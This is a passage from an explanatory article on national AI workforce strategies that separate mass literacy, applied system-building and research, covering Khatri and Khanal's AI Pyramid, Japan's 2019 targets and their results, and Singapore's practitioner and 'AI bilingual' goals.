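# National AI workforce strategies that separate mass literacy, applied system-building and frontier research

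## What does it mean to divide a country's AI workforce into layers?

A layered AI workforce strategy is a government plan that groups people by what they need to be able to do with artificial intelligence (AI), then trains, funds or recruits each group differently. There are usually three layers. The literacy layer is the broad population that uses AI and must judge its outputs but does not build it. People in the applied layer build, adapt, integrate and maintain AI systems inside organisations. The research layer, by far the smallest, develops new AI methods and models. Some governments only describe the layers, while Japan set a numerical target for each.

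A hospital can show the difference between the layers. Suppose it uses a language model, a type of AI that produces text, to summarize each patient's notes before a change of shift. A nurse checks the summary against the chart, because the model may have left out an allergy or stated a dose that nobody prescribed. An engineer in the IT department connected the model to the patient records. She decides which records it can read, logs its output, and finds out what broke when the supplier releases a new version. A researcher, who probably works at a university or an AI company and may never have seen the ward, develops a training method that makes such models invent fewer facts. The nurse and the researcher could not do each other's jobs, since the nurse could not develop the training method and the researcher would be a poor judge of whether a summary has left out something that matters on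 a night shift.

### Why governments plan for the layers separately

The basic case for dividing the workforce into layers is that they need very different amounts of training. A short course in AI literacy might take ten hours. The United Kingdom's Skills Bootcamps, which include one in data and AI, last up to 16 weeks, according to the OECD. Sixteen weeks of full-time study is about 600 hours, and a four-year doctorate is closer to 7,000.

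Costs differ between the layers in much the same way. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which brings AI tools and lessons into schools, started in 2025 with EUR 3.2 million for more than 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers, or about EUR 140 a head. If a doctoral student costs EUR 30,000 a year (an illustrative figure that excludes computing), a four-year doctorate costs as much as the Estonian scheme spends on about 850 people. Fewer people need the more expensive training, and the OECD expects most workers to need only AI literacy. Sending every nurse to a 16-week bootcamp would take them away from patients for training that few of them would use. But if a country offered only ten-hour courses, nobody would be trained to connect an AI model to patient records.

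| Layer | In the hospital | What governments usually fund | Rough time per learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | Nurse who checks the summary | School curricula, short and online courses, training vouchers | Hours to weeks |
| Applied | Engineer who connects the model to the records | Degrees, apprenticeships, bootcamps, subsidies to employers | Months to years |
| Research | Researcher who devises the training method | Doctorates, computing power, visas for foreign scientists | Several years |

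Computing power lets researchers run experiments, and visas bring in people already trained in other countries, but neither trains anyone. The other instruments are ordinary education policy. Finland offers its online course Elements of AI free to all citizens, and Korea planned vouchers worth up to KRW 350,000 a year for about 10,000 adults aged 30 and over to spend on AI and digital courses. In 2021, five Polish universities used EU money to open master's programmes and specialisations in AI and related subjects. Few countries seem to cover the whole range, though. When the OECD surveyed 21 of its members, 14 had paid for training specific to AI. Nine of those funded training for AI professionals and seven funded AI literacy for the general public, so between two and seven did both.

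### The AI Pyramid

*The AI Pyramid* (Khatri and Khanal, January 2026) gives the clearest statement of the design, setting out three capabilities that a society needs. Khatri and Khanal both work at NAAMII, a research institute in Nepal, and at Tangible Careers.

Khatri and Khanal's base layer is "AI Native" capability. It covers the same people as the literacy layer but requires more than knowledge. They describe a habit of framing problems so that a model can work on them, questioning its output, and recognising when to leave AI out of a decision. The middle layer, "AI Foundation" capability, corresponds to the applied layer. It covers designing, building, integrating and maintaining systems, and does not require expertise in frontier research. The top layer, "AI Deep" capability, covers people who create new model architectures, learning algorithms and training methods. It also includes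 anyone who applies frontier techniques to make breakthroughs in fields such as health or energy, so it is somewhat wider than AI research in the strict sense.

They say the pyramid's shape shows how many people each capability needs and which capabilities depend on others. In their account, it does not show rank, and nobody has to move up from one layer to the next. They call the base the most critical layer because the layers above cannot function without it.

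The claim about numbers is easier to accept than the claim about dependence. In the hospital, the nurse depends on the engineer and the engineer on the researcher, because without a model and a connection there is no summary to check. Khatri and Khanal themselves write that research advances spread outward to builders and eventually to users. The benefit depends on the nurse, since a summary that nobody checks may be worse than none, but the researcher can publish a training method whether or not any nurse can read its results critically. Dependence therefore runs in both directions, and the image of a stone base holding up a peak shows only one of them. Khatri and Khanal cite a finding by Hosseinioun and colleagues that advanced skills presuppose foundational ones, but that finding concerns how skills build on each other, and Khatri and Khanal extend it to whole populations themselves.

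*The AI Pyramid* is a conceptual paper. Khatri and Khanal collected no data on any country, and they list as an open question whether societies with a more balanced spread of the three capabilities are more productive, resilient or inclusive. Their warning that one layer can get so far ahead of another that its skills go to waste is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Their figures come from other research. Most prominently, they cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 15% on average and by about 30% among novices. That finding is about a company giving its staff a tool, and it has little bearing on whether a country should plan in layers.

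### Where the idea of unequal investment comes from

Khatri and Khanal took the principle of investing differently in different groups from the study of personnel management. Lepak and Snell (1999), in *The human resource architecture*, started from the observation that employees' skills are not all of equal strategic importance to a firm. Their theory sorts those skills on two scales. Value is what the skills can earn the firm, set against what they cost. Uniqueness is how specific they are to that firm. Each combination has its own way of obtaining the skills:

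- Where skills are valuable and unique, the firm develops its own people over time.
- Where they are valuable but common, it hires people who already have them.
- Where they are neither, it contracts the work out.
- Where they are unique but of low value to the business, it forms an alliance with an outside partner.

A hospital could apply this fairly directly. It hires nurses who have already qualified, might want to grow its own engineers once they know its peculiar records system, and would reach the researcher through a partnership with a university. Khatri and Khanal also expect few organisations to need frontier researchers on staff, but they do not place their three layers on Lepak and Snell's two scales. A country also differs from a firm, because a government has to plan even for people whom a firm could choose not to employ because it does not need their skills.

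The evidence for the theory also has a gap that matters for national planning. *The human resource architecture model* (2020), a review of 205 articles that make substantial use of the theory, counts 18 studies of whether firms manage staff differently according to the value and uniqueness of their skills. Fifteen support the idea and three partly support it. But the reviewers found no study of whether firms perform better when they match their investment to the type of staff, which is the claim that a layered strategy takes from the theory. Some industrial relations scholars have also objected that the theory treats the motivation of less-skilled staff as unimportant. That assumption would be a problem in a national plan, where the largest layer includes nearly everyone.

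### Training as permanent infrastructure

The AI Pyramid proposes that governments stop running AI training as separate programmes and maintain it permanently, as infrastructure. Khatri and Khanal think AI skills, especially in the applied layer, don't keep their value well enough for a course that ends with a certificate to make sense. They cite work by Deming and Noray showing that the earnings advantage of applied science and engineering degrees falls sharply within the first decade of a career.

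The infrastructure would measure what people can do, let them keep learning on real problems at work, and issue credentials that other employers will trust. The nurse might practise on real summaries during her shifts, be rechecked on whether she still catches errors after the hospital changes models, and receive a record of the result that her next employer accepts. A government would have a shared, regularly updated list of AI skills, linked to occupations and courses, so that planners can see which layer is short of people.

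This is sensible as a diagnosis, but Khatri and Khanal don't estimate its costs. Their evidence for learning through real problems is also general. A 2009 synthesis by Strobel and van Barneveld found that problem-based learning led to better long-term retention and skills than conventional teaching, which did better on short-term retention in standardised board examinations. Nobody could have tested then whether the same holds for learning to use AI.

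### Literacy and fluency

Strategies for the largest layer depend on the term "literacy", which has no universally accepted definition in the field, according to *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026). The OECD and many others use the definition from Long and Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), which describes AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work.

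To add detail to the definition, Long and Magerko reviewed 150 documents, including AI textbooks, university syllabi and opinion polls, and arrived at 17 competencies under five questions. Four come under "What is AI?", including the ability to tell which devices and services use AI. Two concern what AI can do. Nine concern how it works, for example that it often learns from data and that the choice of training examples affects the results. One covers ethics, and the last, on how people perceive AI, is recognizing that people program it. None of the 17 requires a learner to write code, although Long and Magerko treat ordinary digital literacy as a prerequisite.

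The nurse most needs the fifth competency, knowing which problems AI handles well and which call for human skill. But the list is dated, with a separate entry for sensors and none for writing instructions for a chatbot. Later frameworks fill that gap. The AI Literacy Framework that the US Department of Labor issued in February 2026 includes directing AI and evaluating its outputs among its five content areas. Evaluating an output includes cross-checking it against trusted sources and looking for missing steps or faulty assumptions, which is close to what the nurse has to do.

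Definitions of AI literacy differ on whether it includes critical evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* treats critical evaluation as an advanced competency that builds on literacy but is not part of it. It cites Long and Magerko in support, although their own definition begins with critical evaluation. If checking outputs counts as advanced, a basic course can leave it out, and a nurse who takes that course may not learn to catch errors that could harm her patient. Long and Magerko's wider definition is therefore better for planning.

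The term "fluency" predates the current wave of AI. In 1999, *Being Fluent with Information Technology*, a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, distinguished fluency from computer literacy. Literacy meant a minimal familiarity with tools such as word processors and e-mail, while fluency meant being able to apply technology productively, recognise when it helps or gets in the way, and adapt as it changes. Working on a computer all day did not necessarily make someone fluent, and the committee gave data entry for medical records as one example. AI fluency similarly means the habit and skill of using AI well in one's own work, beyond knowing what it is. A widely taught framework by Dakan and Feller divides it into delegation, description, discernment and diligence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that frameworks of this kind describe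 skills but do not measure them.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, tried to observe fluency directly by having an AI model grade each user's fluency in about 27,000 conversations between anonymous users and ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. The most fluent users ran into failures in 64% of conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. However, 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent, whose failed conversations mostly seemed to end well. A nurse who accepts every summary would likewise notice few problems.

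Some of this contrast follows from the method. The grading model counted passive acceptance as a sign of low fluency, so users graded as low-fluency would tend to accept things passively. Other models labelled the failures, which makes that result less circular, but pushing back also makes a failure visible. The chatbots in the sample are also much less capable than current ones.

### Layers, levels and roles

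Fluency is a level of proficiency, since one person can have more or less of it, but official documents often mix levels of proficiency with layers of people. DigComp 3.0, the digital competence framework that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published in November, has four true levels of proficiency, from basic to highly advanced. According to SwissCore's *Europe’s new spellbook for computer wizards*, a person at the basic level can carry out simple tasks under guidance, and a person at the highest level can solve complex, specialised problems and guide others. The nurse might reach the highest level in checking AI summaries and teach the whole ward, but she would still belong to the literacy layer because she builds nothing. A newly hired engineer belongs to the applied layer even if she needs help with everything.

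A job role is a bundle of tasks under one title, and it can span more than one layer. For example, some hospitals employ nurses who spend part of the week working on the ward and the rest configuring its software.

Some frameworks mix these layers. *Thematic Working Group 5* (2026), a paper on AI literacy in teaching, defines literacy as understanding, using and evaluating AI and, "at advanced levels", designing or adapting AI solutions. This definition treats applied system-building as an advanced form of literacy. The consultancy Deloitte uses "fluency" to cover using, choosing and building AI tools, and matches these skills to roles and career levels. This may work inside one agency, where a manager knows the staff, but a ministry that counted graduates of an "advanced AI literacy" course as system-builders would overstate how many engineers it has. The Department of Labor more carefully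 separates literacy, which it treats as a baseline for every job, from the more advanced work of managing and building systems. It also notes that some people use "fluency" and "proficiency" for different degrees of mastery, while others use them as synonyms for literacy.

Even careful definitions leave some people near the border between layers. Khatri and Khanal list designing automated workflows among the skills of their base layer, but they also give a data practitioner who designs them as an example of the layer above. Under their framework, a nurse who sets up a tool to draft her handover notes every evening could belong to either layer.

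## How did Japan set a target for each layer, and what came of it?

Japan was early to put a number on each layer. Its government announced the figures in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, in the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019). The council, a cabinet-level body, wanted Japan to have the best AI workforce in the world relative to its population. It compared mathematics, data science and AI to "reading, writing, abacus", a traditional Japanese phrase for basic schooling, and set these yearly targets for 2025:

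- All high-school graduates, about 1 million people, would have basic literacy in the three subjects.
- All university and technical-college graduates, about 500,000 people, would have an introductory competence.
- About 250,000 graduates would be able to apply the subjects in their own fields.
- About 2,000 people would reach expert level, around 100 of them top class.
- About 1 million working adults would get the chance to learn the basics.

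The targets overlap, so adding them up would count many people more than once. Someone who finishes high school, takes an introductory AI course at university and then learns to apply AI to chemistry counts toward three of them. The council also wanted about 1 million people a year to learn to solve regional problems with AI, a target it listed under applied education without giving a calculation. *Promoting Mathematics, Data Science and AI Education at Universities* (Imagawa, 2026), a set of slides from an education ministry official, shows the strategy's targets as a pyramid that omits the regional target and the one for working adults.

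### Where the numbers came from

The council explained most of its figures in footnotes. For adults, it started from a workforce of about 60 million and wanted a quarter of them, or 15 million people, to have some education in data science and AI within ten years. New graduates would supply 5 million of these, at 500,000 a year, leaving 10 million to come from people already in work, or 1 million a year. The council did not explain why it chose a quarter. A fifth would have made the target for working adults 700,000 a year, and a third would have made it 1.5 million.

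The applied target came from student numbers. Each university year group had about 160,000 students in science, engineering, agriculture, medicine and dentistry. The council added about 30% of the 370,000 students in the humanities and social sciences, or roughly 110,000, which brings the sum to 270,000, although the target is 250,000. According to Science & Technology Office Tokyo's *Japan aims to produce 250,000 AI experts a year*, a draft of the plan three months earlier had reached 250,000 by combining 120,000 science and technology students, 60,000 health science students and 70,000 liberal arts students (17% of their group). The expected share of humanities students nearly doubled between March and June while the total stayed the same, so the total was probably chosen first.

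The council based its target of 2,000 experts on the roughly 6,000 Japanese companies with capital of at least 1 billion yen, and its target of 100 top-class experts on the country's roughly 500 industries. It did not explain how it derived the targets from these numbers. One reading is that each large company could take on a new expert every three years, and each industry a top-class one every five.

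None of these calculations uses measured demand for skills. The number of large companies comes closest, but it is not a count of jobs. Forecasts of demand already existed. The draft plan came with a warning that Japan would be short of 300,000 AI experts by the end of 2020, and a study commissioned by the economy ministry in March 2019 estimated that the shortage of advanced IT workers would reach up to 545,000 in 2030. The council could have calculated a yearly number of graduates from either figure, but its footnotes show no such calculation.

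Counting students instead made some sense, because nobody in 2019 could have known which AI skills employers would want in 2025, and a ministry can change what universities teach far more easily than what companies hire for. But a target based on student numbers goes out of date when those numbers change. Imagawa gives a projection in which university entrants fall from 627,000 in 2021 to 460,000 in 2040. That would be fewer than the 500,000 graduates in the literacy target, even though the economy might need more people with AI skills.

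### A school subject, certificates and subsidies

The main measure in high schools was a new subject, "Information Study I", usually called Information I. It has been compulsory since 2022 and covers programming, the basics of networks, security and databases, and how to use them to solve problems. The council also wanted the government to consider adding the subject to the national university entrance examination from the 2024 financial year, and to direct subsidies towards private universities that tested applicants on it. The national examination has included Information I since January 2025.

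The first pupils to start high school under the new curriculum graduated in March 2025, just in time for the target year. Because the subject is compulsory, the government could expect nearly all of them to have taken it. But taking the subject does not guarantee that they acquired basic literacy, which was the target.

Universities and technical colleges kept control of their own curricula, so the government used certification. The education minister certifies programmes that count towards a degree and meet set conditions, at literacy level since 2021 and at applied level since 2022. *Programmes Certified in 2025* (2025), by the education publisher Obunsha, describes what they teach. Literacy programmes cover how data affects society, how to read and handle data, and the ethical and legal problems of using data and AI. Applied programmes teach students to extract meaning from data, use it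 to improve practice, and solve problems with AI in their own discipline.

The certificate was not hard to get. Obunsha's *Programmes Certified in 2022* (2022) reported that the ministry approved every programme that applied that year, 139 at literacy level and 68 at applied level. Universities may have prepared well, but the programmes are often short. The education ministry's *Certification Results for 2026* (2026) lists 46 newly certified literacy programmes, 26 of which require two credits and four only one. A Japanese bachelor's degree normally requires at least 124 credits. One of the single-credit programmes is at Ichinomiya Kenshin University, which trains nurses.

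The applied programmes vary much more. On the same list, the International University of Health and Welfare requires two credits, while the information sciences faculty at Hiroshima City University requires 32. A student with 32 credits may well be on the way to the applied layer, but one with two credits has more likely learned to use AI sensibly in healthcare and would still belong to the literacy layer. The figure of 250,000 is therefore not a count of future system-builders.

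The ministry also gives a "Plus" label to programmes it considers especially good. In 2026 it chose two, both at the applied level. Kumamoto University requires students to take a problem-solving course that uses data from a professional football league, and adds security training for the region's semiconductor industry. In the University of Toyama's engineering faculty, students build a system, design a business around it and present the result in a public contest.

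Universities had financial reasons to take part. The council wanted the government to consider their progress on AI education when it set grants for national universities and subsidies for private ones. The government also funds a consortium of universities. The consortium writes model curricula, develops teaching materials and databases, and has a lead university in each of nine regions, according to the education ministry's *Certification System for Mathematics, Data Science and AI Programmes* (2026). About 300 institutions belonged to it by March 2024. A small college could therefore start a course without designing it from scratch.

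Japan later spent much more on whole degrees. Recruit College Management (2025), a magazine for university administrators, reports that the education ministry got 300.2 billion yen in the 2022 financial year for a fund to expand science and computing. The fund helps public and private universities convert faculties to digital and green subjects, and separately supports advanced computing education. Obunsha's *New Science and Computing Places Continue to Grow* (2026) estimates that the projects chosen so far will add about 22,000 entry places by 2030, including places converted from other subjects. Some universities have already abandoned their projects. The new degrees match the applied layer better than a two-credit course does, but they include green technology as well as computing, and 22,000 places is less than a tenth of the official applied target.

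### Places, enrolments and completions

Japan nominally reached both university targets. The economy ministry's *Certification System for Mathematics, Data Science and AI Programmes* (2025) gives the official count for August of the target year, and the education ministry has since published the count for August 2026.

| University programmes | Target for 2025 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
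| Certified at literacy level | none | 592 | 655 |
| Literacy places per year group | 500,000 | about 550,000 | about 610,000 |
| Certified at applied level | none | 366 | 421 |
| Applied places per year group | 250,000 | about 250,000 | about 290,000 |

Both ministries count "places" as the number of students in each year group who can take a certified programme, not the number who enrol or finish. If a university opens an optional programme to 2,000 students and 200 sign up, the count still rises by 2,000. The council's target was for graduates to acquire the skills, so the official count measures an earlier step than the target.

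The council intended to reach all students, but the 550,000 literacy places do not show that the government did so. In August 2025 only 51.4% of universities, junior colleges and technical colleges had a certified literacy programme, and 21.7% had a certified applied-level programme. The certified institutions must be larger than average to offer so many places. Students elsewhere may take uncertified AI courses.

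The ministries' announcements give no national completion figure. Some universities publish their own, and these differ a great deal:

- At Okayama University, 2,278 students enrolled in the literacy programme in the 2024 academic year and 2,261 completed it, according to Okayama University's *Enrolments and Completions by Faculty* (2025). Its yearly intake is about 2,200, so the programme reaches practically everyone.
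- At the University of Fukui, 3,435 students were eligible for the literacy programme in 2024 and 408 completed it, as the University of Fukui's *Self-Assessment for 2024* (2025) reports. That is 12%, although the eligible students probably span several year groups, so a larger share will finish before they graduate.
- At the Kitami Institute of Technology, all of the students who entered in 2021 met the literacy requirements and 58.9% met the applied ones. For 2022 entrants the shares were 99.5% and 46.9%, according to the Kitami Institute of Technology (2026).

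Kitami's results are the most useful for judging the applied target because they follow whole year groups up to graduation. Only about half of the students finished, even though Kitami is an engineering university, where applied AI should appeal to more students than in a literature department. If half of all students with an applied place completed the programme, Japan would produce around 145,000 a year instead of 290,000. Three universities are far too few to establish a national rate, but the gap between places and completions could easily be large enough for Japan to miss its target despite having enough places.

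Students' own reports suggest the same. Koiwai (2025), in *Some Universities Lag in Data Science*, describes a national survey in which 53% of university students said they had gained knowledge and skills in mathematics, statistics and data science, up from 51% two years earlier. Only foreign languages scored lower, at 26%. *Results of the Fourth Trial National Student Survey* (2025) explains that the education ministry ran the survey at the 540 universities, out of 787, that agreed to take part. About 130,000 of roughly 1 million students replied, so the results may not represent all students, and the question covered far more than AI. Many of the final-year students had also entered university when few programmes had certificates. Still, the number of places grew rapidly while the share of students who said they had learned these subjects barely changed.

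It is even harder to see an effect on the workforce. Japan fell from 23rd in 2019 to 30th of 69 economies in 2025 in the World Digital Competitiveness Ranking, published by the business school IMD, and came 65th for digital and technological skills. The ranking does not test the education strategy, because a few year groups of graduates hardly change a workforce of 60 million. For the same reason, university courses alone could not have achieved the council's original ambition of leading the world by 2025. The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022) says that Japan was achieving its education goals but that the effects on human resources were not yet fully visible.

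### What happened to the 2,000 experts?

The research layer has no certified programmes and no result comparable to the university counts. In January 2026, Imagawa still showed the target of 2,000 experts a year, but gave results only for the literacy and applied levels.

Part of the problem is that the council never defined an expert precisely enough to count one. It described experts as world-class people who can create innovations that make full use of data science and AI. About 2,800 students a year were already completing master's degrees in AI research in 2019, so if all of them counted as experts, Japan had met its target of 2,000 a year before announcing it. If an expert is someone who has already produced an important innovation, 2,000 a year is a very large number for any country, and nobody could confirm it until years after the training ended.

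The council did plan measures for this group, including data science programmes for graduate students and people with doctorates, more chances for young researchers to work abroad, and a new AI division in MITOU, a government programme for exceptional programmers. It also wanted universities and research institutes to recruit more foreigners and do more of their administration in English. The university consortium has since taken on strengthening doctoral programmes in data science and computer science. These measures may have produced good researchers, but the government cannot count them without a definition.

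### The shortage of teachers

In August 2019, the Japan Times reported that critics called the plan to train 250,000 people a year unrealistic, mainly because Japan did not have enough people to teach the courses. The shortage was largely due to pay. Data scientists could earn up to 12 million yen a year, while university teachers earned an average of 5.52 million and high-school teachers 4.32 million. Yuki Matsumoto, chief technology officer of the internet company DMM.com, argued that universities would struggle to get AI specialists into classrooms unless they matched private salaries.

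The places nevertheless appeared on time. I'm inclined to

 credit the modest length of the courses for this more than any success in hiring. Critics pictured 250,000 AI experts, who would have needed expert teachers. A lecturer in agriculture or economics can teach much of a short course with a model curriculum and shared materials, and the council had planned from the start to make use of online courses. The objection may still hold for a 32-credit programme, and the count of places cannot settle it, because it contains no information about who teaches the courses or how well.

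The government also tried to train more university statistics teachers. In a programme that began in 2021, senior academics trained younger ones, who would then train graduate students. The programme aimed to produce at least 30 teachers within five years and about 500 statistics experts within ten. The Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *2026 General Meeting Agenda* (2026) reports results far above the goals, and the institute has started a successor programme with its own centre for training university teachers. Training teachers is a sensible response to a shortage, since each can train many students, but 30 would be too few for the more than 600 institutions with certified programmes. The decision to continue suggests that Japan still needs more of them.

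A more fundamental early criticism came from NIRA, a Japanese think tank, which warned in an opinion paper that the plan could waste a great deal of money unless policymakers first asked how AI creates value and how leading companies and universities obtain their talent. The footnotes partly support this criticism, because they start from the number of students rather than from what graduates would do. The certification system has since given employers a small role. Two of the six members of the 2026 review committee work for companies, NEC and NTT Data Mathematical Systems.

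### Japan's plans after 2025

The target year, 2025, passed without new numerical targets for the university levels. The education ministry still listed the 2025 targets beside its results in August 2026, and it continues to certify programmes. The government's Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025, adopted in June 2025, kept the aim of training large numbers of people in mathematics, data science and AI.

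The ministry has made smaller changes to the system. Since 2025 it has certified programmes against a model curriculum revised in February 2024. Certificates from 2021 ran out in March 2026, and the education ministry (2026) renewed those of 77 literacy programmes for three years from April. It renewed one more in August, so all 78 programmes in the first group have apparently kept their certificates. It has also stopped awarding the Plus label at literacy level, where 33 programmes had received it.

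Policy for working adults has changed more. In 2022 the government introduced one skills standard for everyone in business and another for people who lead digital projects. It also adopted a broader target of training 2.3 million digital specialists by the end of the 2026 financial year. The economy ministry's *Realising a Digital Society* lists this target among its main goals. The target covers digital skills in general, so it cannot show whether Japan ever gave 1 million adults a year the chance to learn about AI.

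In May 2026 the government was preparing to set up a Reskilling and Talent Development Promotion Council, according to Asia Education Review's *Japan Launches National AI And Chip Workforce Push* (2026). The council would help workers move into 17 strategic sectors, including AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, shipbuilding and defence. It would probably sit in the Cabinet Secretariat, with support from the ministries for labour, education and the economy. Ministries and industry groups would work out which skills each sector lacks, and universities and training companies would then build certified courses around them. The government was also considering help with tuition fees.

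This reverses the 2019 approach, in which the government first chose how many people to train and left universities to fit courses to that number. Starting from shortages should make it easier to tell whether training leads to a job. It also puts AI on a list with shipbuilding, where a worker may need skills in equipment maintenance or production data analysis more than anything in the AI curriculum. The plan reported in May had no separate targets for AI literacy, applied skills or research.

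## How have other governments drawn the lines?

Singapore, Indonesia and South Korea wrote their current plans after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By then millions of people were using AI without having studied it, which Japan's planners could not have seen in 2019. All three governments still separate people who use AI from people who build it. They disagree about where to put people in between, such as an accountant who can set up an AI tool for her team but could not train a model. South Korea's plan mostly counts schools and universities instead of people.

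### Singapore's creators, practitioners and users

Singapore launched its second national AI strategy in December 2023. Wong (2023), in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, a speech he gave as deputy prime minister, sorted talent into three categories. The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) defines them in more detail:

- Creators are top-tier people in industry and universities who do cutting-edge research and come up with new uses for AI.
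- Practitioners are tech workers who can create, implement and deploy AI systems in organisations at scale. Wong described them as data and machine-learning scientists and engineers.
- Users are businesses and ordinary workers who can use AI products to become more productive.

These are close but not identical to the research, applied and literacy layers. Creators include people who develop products, so a start-up founder could be a creator without having invented a new method. Users include companies as well as people, which makes them hard to count.

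Singapore set a numerical target only for practitioners. Wong wanted to more than triple their number to 15,000, from a starting figure that the Economic Development Board gives as about 4,500. The government now describes this as a five-year goal, which puts the deadline around the end of 2028.

Singapore's target of 15,000 counts the practitioners in the country at one time. An engineer who arrives from abroad adds as much to the total as one who trains locally, and an engineer who emigrates reduces it. Japan's targets count the people who finish their education each year, wherever they go afterwards. Singapore's measure is probably more useful to employers, who care whether there is anyone to hire. It is a weaker measure of training, because Singapore could reach 15,000 largely through immigration, and Wong said the country would welcome foreign professionals as well as train more locals.

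Singapore's government set no target for the number of creators. Wong expected the number to be small but thought that a few such people could have an outsized effect. The strategy relied on a dedicated team to recruit them, and on part-time posts or arrangements that let them work partly overseas. By May 2026, nine international researchers were collaborating with local academics under a visiting professorship scheme. Singapore avoided Japan's problem of setting a target for experts whom nobody had defined, but it has no benchmark for judging whether nine is a good result.

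Singapore had no target for AI users either. In early February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the government had a target for the number of workers taking AI courses. The Ministry of Education replied in *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026) that it did not. According to the ministry, more than 105,000 people took up 137,000 places in 2025 on about 1,600 courses that the national skills agency supports.

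### Why Singapore added AI bilingual workers

A month later, the government set a target for a new group, promising to support 100,000 workers in becoming "AI bilingual" in *National AI Impact Programme* (2026), a factsheet from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). In its May 2026 update to the national strategy, the Government of Singapore confirmed the figure and gave the programme three years. It also aims, separately, to upskill 40,000 tech professionals over three years.

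Singapore's government defines AI bilingual people as professionals, managers, executives and researchers who have mastered their own field and know enough about AI to integrate it meaningfully into their work. Teo (2026), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, gave the example of Geraldine Lau, who has worked as an auditor at KPMG for 27 years. After her employer trained her, Lau built an AI agent that extracts important information from company announcements for audit reviews. The agent is faster than she is, but it looks for the right information because she knows what an auditor needs. She uses the hours it saves to assess risk.

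The Government of Singapore added the group partly because AI had become cheaper and easier to use, so technical skill was less of an obstacle and knowing which problems in a field were worth solving mattered more. It called its recognition of people who are not AI specialists the biggest shift in its thinking about talent since 2023.

Basic use of AI had also spread without a target. About three quarters of the workforce already used it, yet most businesses were still experimenting and few had seen large returns. Another introductory course would do little for a company whose staff all use a chatbot but whose accounts department works as it did in 2022. That company needs someone who understands accounts to redesign the department's work.

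The third reason was inequality between companies. In 2024, 62.5% of larger companies had adopted AI, compared with 14.5% of small and medium-sized ones. Teo warned that a small group of companies could pull away from the rest, which employ most of the workforce. A firm with twelve employees is unlikely to hire a machine-learning engineer, but it probably has an accountant, perhaps part-time. The programme therefore started with accountancy and law, which serve many industries and whose work AI can affect heavily. Marketing and human resources are to follow.

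The 2026 update changed what the government meant by talent by adding a new group, AI bilingual workers, to the talent chapter. In the 2023 document, that chapter covers only creators and practitioners, and ordinary workers come under a separate chapter on capabilities.

It is less clear which layer AI bilingual workers belong to. Lau built something, which people in the literacy layer by definition do not do, but nobody would ask her to maintain KPMG's computer systems. Most of these workers are probably best understood as members of the literacy layer who are highly fluent in AI, and a minority as part-time builders. The government stretches the term further to cover scientists who use AI in their research and AI experts who know a scientific field well. Its definition requires "sufficient AI capability", but a biologist designing a vaccine needs far more of that than a tax accountant does.

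### What a bilingual accountant learns

The first course illustrates the standard. The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it in July 2026, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *60,000 Accountancy and Corporate Finance Professionals to Be AI-Ready Over Three Years* (2026). Learners first use general tools like ChatGPT and Claude for common tasks, such as building a workflow that analyses financial statements. They then move on to the work of a particular role, such as auditing or tax. The whole programme takes 30 hours online, which is longer than a ten-hour literacy course but far shorter than the several hundred hours of a bootcamp for system-builders.

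The institute hopes to train 60,000 people in three years, about half of the profession. If all of them count towards the national goal of 100,000, accountancy alone would supply 60% of it.

The early results look very different depending on what the government counts. The institute announced in *Singapore Advances Towards Building an AI Fluent Accountancy Profession* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026) that, after two months, more than 15,000 people had enrolled, over 250 had earned a digital badge and almost 80 had finished all 30 hours. Completions were about 0.5% of enrolments, but it is too early to judge the completion rate because people study at their own pace and many had only just joined. If enrolments continued at the same speed, the institute would reach its 60,000 within eight months of the launch, while the number of bilingual accountants could still be small. *More than 15,000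 sign up for national accounting body's AI programme* (Yeo, 2026) reports that the institute was already preparing Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese versions.

Other training targets overlap with this one. CNA's *Over 80,000 finance workers to get AI training by 2028* (2026) describes an initiative in which 23 financial institutions have committed to training their entire Singapore workforce. An accountant at a bank could be counted in both programmes, so adding 80,000 to 100,000 would overstate the total.

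Teo has said that no single metric will show whether the national programme has succeeded, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to monitor employment, wage growth as it rolls out AI programme*. The government will watch employment and wages, among other indicators. Those are the outcomes that matter to workers, but a recession or a boom could easily affect them more than a 30-hour course does.

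### The 40,000 tech professionals

The target of 40,000 tech professionals covers a different group from the 15,000 practitioners. A practitioner has skills in fields such as data science and machine learning. A tech professional can be any kind of software engineer, and IMDA also includes final-year students of information and digital technologies, according to EDB's *IMDA to upskill 40,000 tech professionals over three years amid AI disruption*. The courses give them AI coding tools and teach them to use AI throughout software development. The government wants them to move from writing code to directing systems of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

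Some of these people might count as practitioners afterwards. Singapore needed about 10,500 more practitioners in 2023, so reclassifying just over a quarter of the 40,000 would meet its target without training or recruiting anyone else. In its May update the government reported "good momentum" towards the 15,000 but gave no current total. The International Science Council (2026) found that Singapore's talent shortages remained acute and that the country still relied heavily on foreign expertise, despite extensive training that includes a national apprenticeship scheme for AI engineers.

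Singapore has not published a budget for each group. It plans to spend more than S$1 billion between 2025 and 2030 on public-sector AI research and developing talent, a sum that covers research centres as well as people. When an opposition member of parliament asked in February 2026 how much the government expected to spend on its AI plans in total, MDDI (2026) gave no figure and referred him to the coming budget debates.

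### Indonesia's 100,000 a year

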